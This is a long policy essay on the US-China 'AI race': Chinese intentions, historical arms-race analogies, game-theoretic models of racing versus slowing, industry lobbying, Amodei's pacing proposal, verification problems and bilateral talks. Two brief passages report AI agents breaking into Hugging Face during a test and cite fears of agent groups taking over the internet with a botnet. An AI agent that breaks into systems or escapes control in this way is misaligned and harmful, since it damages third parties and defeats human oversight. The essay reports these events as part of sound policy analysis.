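Fast growth in AI budgets alone would prove little, because spending on any new technology starts small. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. But the 2021 request is less than a sixth of Bloomberg's count for 2020, so the two figures must rest on different definitions of AI.

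Wallace's test counts only military spending. But if superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage, a private data centre might matter more than the whole drone budget, and two countries could be racing while their defence budgets stayed flat. The test is a good reason to avoid the phrase "arms race" for now, but it can't show what China is trying to build.

Scharre thinks the situation is better described as a "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. States can easily fall into one because it can arise without unusual spending or any wish to win.

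### What China is trying to do

American fears of an AI race with China date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goals of leading the world in AI and building an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the industry target is only slightly above later market forecasts. A government that expected AGI to transform the world economy would probably have aimed much higher.

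The newer documents are also mostly about using AI. Transformer reports that the "AI Plus" plan of 2025 never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an American could read the phrase as a plan to match human intelligence even if its drafters meant software with many uses.

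Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. China's leaders have not made it a national priority, and no Chinese Manhattan Project has appeared. Matthew Rendall and two colleagues agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, adding that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

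Funding also suggests that China is not racing the United States to AGI. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project, which it would have to do to build the largest models quickly.

Other evidence suggests that China is racing. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described AGI as only a stage on the way to superintelligence. His company had already promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years. The state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to mobilise the whole nation's resources to become self-reliant in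 AI chips and software.

William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that China is seriously pursuing AGI by routes other than larger language models, with state support for AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns in a physical body. Transformer describes some of the same work. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Transformer concludes from this that China is not in the same race as the United States, while Hannas sees a rival programme that Washington has overlooked. If Zhu is right, progress will probably depend on robots and long experience with real objects, and a sudden jump in capability is less likely.

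Public documents could not reveal a secret programme. Changes in behaviour, such as concentrating chips in one place or stopping the best laboratories from publishing their work, would be better evidence. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters article reporting that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. But Chinese companies still give away many of their best models, which would be odd in a race for sole possession of superintelligence.

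Most likely, Beijing wants to lead in using AI and to stop depending on American chips, several Chinese companies want AGI, and the state has not yet organised a crash programme to develop it. That could change within months, and outsiders might learn of it late.

American policy is also less single-minded than the speeches suggest. The administration lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration's former AI chief, David Sacks, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, which a country can pursue for decades without building superintelligence.

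### Racing a rival who has stopped

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler soon feared a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had uranium, excellent physicists and an army research programme. But early in 1942 German army officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the scientists then worked mainly on a reactor. The Manhattan Project began in earnest the same year, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

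In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because he had joined it only to deter Hitler. Almost everyone else stayed. The project had begun as insurance against a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered, and the United States used the finished bomb on Japan.

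The comparison with AI is weak in one important way. The Allies were already fighting Germany and had no safe way to check its nuclear progress, and if they had guessed wrong, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs. The United States and China are at peace, and American researchers can download Chinese models and test them.

American secrecy also failed to prevent a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

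The missile gap is closer to today's situation because it arose in peacetime. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had four in service, fewer than the United States had.

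Kennedy's government still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and completed a fleet of 41 missile submarines. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built enough long-range missiles to match the United States around 1970. The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped to create a real American lead, and then a race to close it.

It is hard to say how much the American mistake caused. The Soviet Union wanted long-range missiles all along, and Khrushchev's bluffing misled Americans as much as their own politicians did. The highest estimates of the Soviet force came from the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles. In AI, too, some of the loudest warnings about China come from companies that would profit from the response.

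Satellite photographs showed that the missile gap did not exist, but they cannot show how capable an AI model is. A mistaken belief about a secret Chinese AI programme might therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did. China is also a much closer rival than the Soviet Union was in 1961, with models only months behind the American ones. The doubtful part of the race story is its account of China's intentions, which are even harder to judge from outside than its capabilities.

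### How the fear could confirm itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one. Talk alone can do harm if it leads people to treat every precaution as an obstacle. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) builds on this argument and adds that race talk makes research groups and companies less willing to speak to each other. Talking about a race can also start one. Arbel and Tokson call this "hyperstition", a borrowed word for a belief that comes true because people act on it.

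Equations like those the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson wrote for arms races in the 1930s show how this could work. Suppose each of two governments spends 100 on AI for its own reasons, plus half of what it believes the other is spending. If both judge correctly, each spends 200. Now suppose one overestimates its rival's spending by 50%. Its own spending rises to 280, and the rival, which judges correctly, raises its spending to 240. The first government sees a 20% increase and concludes that it was right to worry, although its own mistake caused the increase.

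Spending levels off in this example because each side matches only half of the other's spending. If each matched all of it on top of its own 100, spending would keep rising until one of them ran out of money.

Scharre gives an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both armies suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage.

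Something similar has happened in AI policy. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who had advised Beijing on AI told the New York Times that the match made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The next year China published its plan to lead the world in AI, which alarmed Washington. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a later stage of this escalation, in which American technology controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

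In these cases the rival reacted mainly to what the other side did. A Chinese official whose country can't buy the best Nvidia chips has a reason to build up a domestic chip industry, whatever Americans call their policy. So we have better evidence that actions provoke a response than that words do.

There is some evidence that American rhetoric affects the debate in China. The White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, just as Chinese and foreign experts were meeting in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. China published its own plan that month, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* contrasts its language of international cooperation with the American talk of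 winning. Beijing gives up nothing by using cooperative language, and the institute suspects it is partly diplomacy. But if both countries have cautious and hawkish officials, a threat from abroad helps the hawks in each.

Researchers at Cambridge published a collection of essays on this problem in June 2026 (Bennett School of Public Policy, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, 2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors worry less about whether the phrase "AI arms race" is accurate than that using it could help bring about such a race.

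### What race messages do to public opinion

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of such messages in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned respondents to four groups. One read that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, another read that an arms race could lead to catastrophic accidents, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no message. Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

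On average, people weakly agreed with both more military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The message about staying ahead of China had no clear effect, but the warning about accidents reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%.

This result counts against the idea that a few words about China make people want a race. But the survey asked everyone a question that mentioned falling behind China, so the control group had also seen the framing. One short paragraph is also a poor test of what years of speeches and headlines do. The survey took place before ChatGPT, when most people had given AI little thought, and it measured the opinions of voters, while people in Washington who talk about a race are mostly trying to persuade officials.

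Newer polls show the same mix of wishes. Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that favours stronger American competition with China. About 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask whether people would still want the rules if China pulled ahead.

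In 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. About three-quarters of Republicans and of Democrats chose caution, even though the other option mentioned being first. The poll probably overstates support for caution, because "careful" and "controlled" are attractive words.

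### Race language in lobbying

AI companies have cited competition with China for nearly ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

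AI companies and politicians have since used the same argument for many purposes. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Altman told senators in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. At the same hearing, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China.

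Companies disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic has used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, which would mean weaker controls. Since the word "race" can be used to support either policy, it doesn't help in choosing between them, though it does make it easier to persuade Congress to adopt either one.

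It is less clear how often invoking China works. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's proposed AI safety law, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them. In 2025 lobbyists invoked China to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

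The argument had a more visible effect in May 2026, when Trump postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would set up a voluntary system in which AI companies consult the government before releasing advanced models. Trump said he did not want to put America's lead over China at risk (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* relays a report by the news site Semafor that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had pressed for the delay.

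The race argument did not prevail for long. Less than two weeks later, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Banks and officials who feared AI-assisted hacking had argued that the danger was immediate. The race argument returned in September, when Trump rejected a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the AI companies' worries as exaggerated or self-serving.

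Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, but he may simply have invested in what he believed. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. These interests do not make either side's claims about China false, but they are a reason to check the claims against Chinese documents and spending.

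### The rivalry under another name

Some people who accept all this still think the critics are arguing about a word. In their view, two states that restrict each other's chips, recruit the same researchers and plan for war over Taiwan are rivals, and would remain so even if Americans described the relationship more gently. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and thinks only money and physical limits hold them back (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). On a panel broadcast by Sinica Podcast, one speaker said "rivalry" was the right word because both sides believe it is. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, answered that rivalry serves particular people and interests.

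Both answers can be true. Scharre expects countries that adopt AI early to gain considerable wealth and power, and rejects only the claim that they are in an arms race. The word matters because rivals can agree on rules or wait for a test result, whereas any delay in a race with a single prize helps the other side. Kahl worries about Chinese influence over the world's AI but argues in *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, that neither country can achieve real dominance.

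Calling the competition a race also helps raise money. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds", an effect its defenders could see as a benefit. In 1958, frightened by the Soviet satellite, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, science teaching and language courses. Supporters had wanted federal money for education for years and got it by presenting it as a defence measure. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry, and competition with China was one of the main arguments for it.

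But the same fear that led politicians to fund language courses also helped lead them to fund 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and they can't always choose which kind of spending it produces. If Ding is right about how technology changes economic leadership, the investment most like the 1958 law would be training ordinary engineers to use AI. Companies that invoke China have more often asked for data centres, government contracts and fewer rules. Power stations, computer science courses at ordinary colleges and better protection against the theft of models would be worth paying for even if China were not racing, and none of them requires a developer to spend less time testing its models.

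## Slowing down without giving up the lead

The main objection to slowing down is that a rival would carry on and take the lead. American companies could probably slow by a few months without losing their lead, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American models. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, and each government would have to check that the other was complying. They could count chips and data centres fairly easily, but would find it much harder to learn what the chips were being used for. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to slow down.

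### When both sides race and when both slow

Suppose the United States and China can each slow down or race. Each values being ahead at 10 points, being level at 5 and being behind at 0. If both slow down, there is no danger. If either races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with −20 points. When that chance is 10%, a country that races alone can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. The table gives America's points first.

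| 10% chance of disaster | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| America races | 7, −2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. America does better by racing whether China slows (7 instead of 5) or races (2.5 instead of −2). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2.5 each, although both could have had 5 by slowing down.

| 20% chance of disaster | China slows | China races |
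|---|---|---|
| America slows | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| America races | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

At a 20% risk of disaster, the game is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Racing alone now brings less than slowing together, so each country will slow if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, it must put that chance above 80%. If the risk of disaster were 30%, a little under 50% would be enough.

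The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes one in six, but this also depends on the size of the prize. If a government expected lasting dominance and valued being ahead at 20 points, racing alone would bring 12 points even at a 20% risk, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. If being behind were as bad as a disaster, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each side would need to be more than 95% sure the other would hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought lagging behind was unacceptable.

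The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 10% and Beijing puts it at 20%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore help even before anyone negotiates limits.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. At a 10% risk, a country that breaks a deal gains 2 points in that round but loses 2.5 points in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. This works only if the rival notices the cheating quickly and the cheater can't turn a one-round gain into a permanent lead.

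### How far America could slow alone

The objection assumes that Chinese developers would maintain their pace if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, estimating that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The estimate starts from computing power. The top American AI companies have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, a larger gap than between the two countries as a whole. Past trends suggest this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies seem to close about half of that gap by distilling American models. They also gain by waiting, since training data that is expensive when new often sells for much less a few months later.

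These figures also give a rough estimate of how much slowing down would shorten the lead. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would lose about three months of a seven-month lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose nearly all of it.

Companies could instead keep building at full speed and hold each model back for an extra six months of tests. ChinaTalk expects they would lose little ground, because Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from. But the delay would not prevent accidents before release, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

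Nobody has good data on how much distillation helps, and it may already be helping less. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. If the safeguards hold, America's lead should grow, leaving more room for caution, but Chinese progress would also depend less on what American companies do.

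### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

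By "pacing" he does not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for others.
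2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, since the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that their companies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A seven-month lead is too short for the extra year or two he wants, even with the roughly two months that ChinaTalk adds for models American companies keep to themselves. Most of that extra time would have to come from an agreement with China, the part of his plan that companies control least.

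In July 2026, more than 1,300 people working at frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to IFP, an American think tank, they called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The government could decide later whether to use that capacity, so people who think it is too early to slow down can still support the letter.

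### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Even a short delay is risky if Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen is right that a country that falls behind in AI cannot catch up. But China has so far stayed within months of the United States despite having far fewer chips. A small lag would become permanent only if AI were close to improving itself very quickly, which is also when Amodei thinks haste is most dangerous.

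Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says what China would lead in. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained units to build and use drones. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor repair, but not about a one-place difference on a leaderboard. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could lead China to think it was running out of time to act, which is the reasoning behind preventive war.

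Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as a weapon that China would control. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control, and that military domination is the danger if they keep it. Bauschard's question about how a lead in models would become domination is harder to answer.

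Others distrust the companies making this argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Limits that the leading companies wrote for themselves could also protect them from newcomers, which is a good reason for governments to set the limits.

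The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

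Any deal would have to settle what happens to the American lead. If both countries halved their pace, China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach America's present level, and it would still be behind when it got there. If both accepted the same ceiling, China would eventually reach it and the lead would disappear. Amodei wants to combine restraint with a democratic lead, which fits the equal slowdown, but China has more reason to accept the ceiling.

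### Safety work without an agreement

Rendall and his colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with China. Acting alone makes most sense if a second country racing would add a lot of danger, and achieves little if one reckless country is almost as dangerous as two. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% when one country races and 40% when both do. If China races, America's expected score is −5 if it races too and −4 if it slows down, so it should slow down even if China doesn't. This result requires the second racer to add at least 16 percentage points of risk.

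Safety research is easier to do alone, because it need not slow anything down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that joint research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. Such research would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. But a method for making a model follow orders reliably would also make it more useful to a rival's army. Tests for deception or dangerous skills give away less, so they are a better place to start.

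### What an agreement would have to verify

A promise to slow down could cover the number of chips, the size of training runs, the use of AI in AI research, or the tests a model must pass before release. Some of these leave far more evidence than others.

| What the two sides might limit | What outsiders could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records, shipments and new chip factories | Smuggled chips and old stocks |
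| Large training runs | Data centres, power lines, cooling equipment | Whether the chips train a model or answer customers |
| AI doing AI research | Almost nothing without access to the company | Which programs run on its computers |
| Tests before release | Published results, reports from evaluators inside | Models that the company never releases |

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A modern AI chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the power lines that serve them.

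This evidence gets weaker as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same result. At that rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, and those chips would draw less than two megawatts, as much as a large hospital might use. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually inspectors could not find every site. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also predicts that better methods will make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement based on chips can therefore provide a delay of years, but probably not decades.

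*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how countries could prepare for a halt in AI development before agreeing to one. They would first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They might later use it for a worldwide halt, until researchers were justifiably confident that they could continue safely. But a government has little reason to let inspectors in if it doubts that its rival would ever use the switch.

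### Why ordinary arms control may fail

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained this reluctance in a 2023 article on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but the more they see, the more the inspected country reveals. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this conflict depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy.

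Intercontinental missiles don't look like any civilian equipment, so the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers by satellite. Uranium enrichment is harder to monitor, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But few countries have many enrichment plants, and inspectors can visit one without learning much about the rest of the economy.

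AI is difficult on both counts. The same chips and often the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army. To find out which, an inspector might need to read the model's instructions and records, and that could expose a company's secrets or a weapon's weaknesses. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than either country could accept.

This reasoning leaves some room for agreement where governments can separate one use of AI from the rest. For example, they could agree to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons without opening every data centre to inspection, though each would still have to trust much of what the other said.

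A different kind of cooperation needs less mutual inspection. Vaynman and Andrew Coe argued in 2015 that the superpowers had in effect colluded to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while keeping their own. The United States and China could similarly keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states. They could track shipments of advanced chips, fit chips with features that report their location, and guard models against theft. Neither would have to show the other its best work. But Chinese companies would have to stop giving away models once the models became dangerous enough, and the two leaders would still be free to race each other. Countries left out would also have reason to object. The Toda Peace Institute similarly criticized Amodei's earlier plan for a coalition of democracies, arguing that a closed group would struggle to verify compliance or gain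 legitimacy.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced one of the first American aims, saying the two countries would work "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). China's commerce ministry said the first talks took place during trade negotiations in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

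After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept its own. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

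Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. He says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government may hesitate to send a warning because it would be revealing to a rival that its own systems had failed.

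Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first standard is broader, and would rule out a ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile, which the second might allow. Neither standard appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

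Trump's position had softened a little. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi and said both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also repeated that whoever wins will win. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such controls help preserve the lead that would let American companies slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is another way to hold China back.

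It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due by November, since neither government seems to have announced it or any results from it by late that month. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways to verify a future agreement, but the topics the two governments have made public do not include counting chips or limiting training runs.
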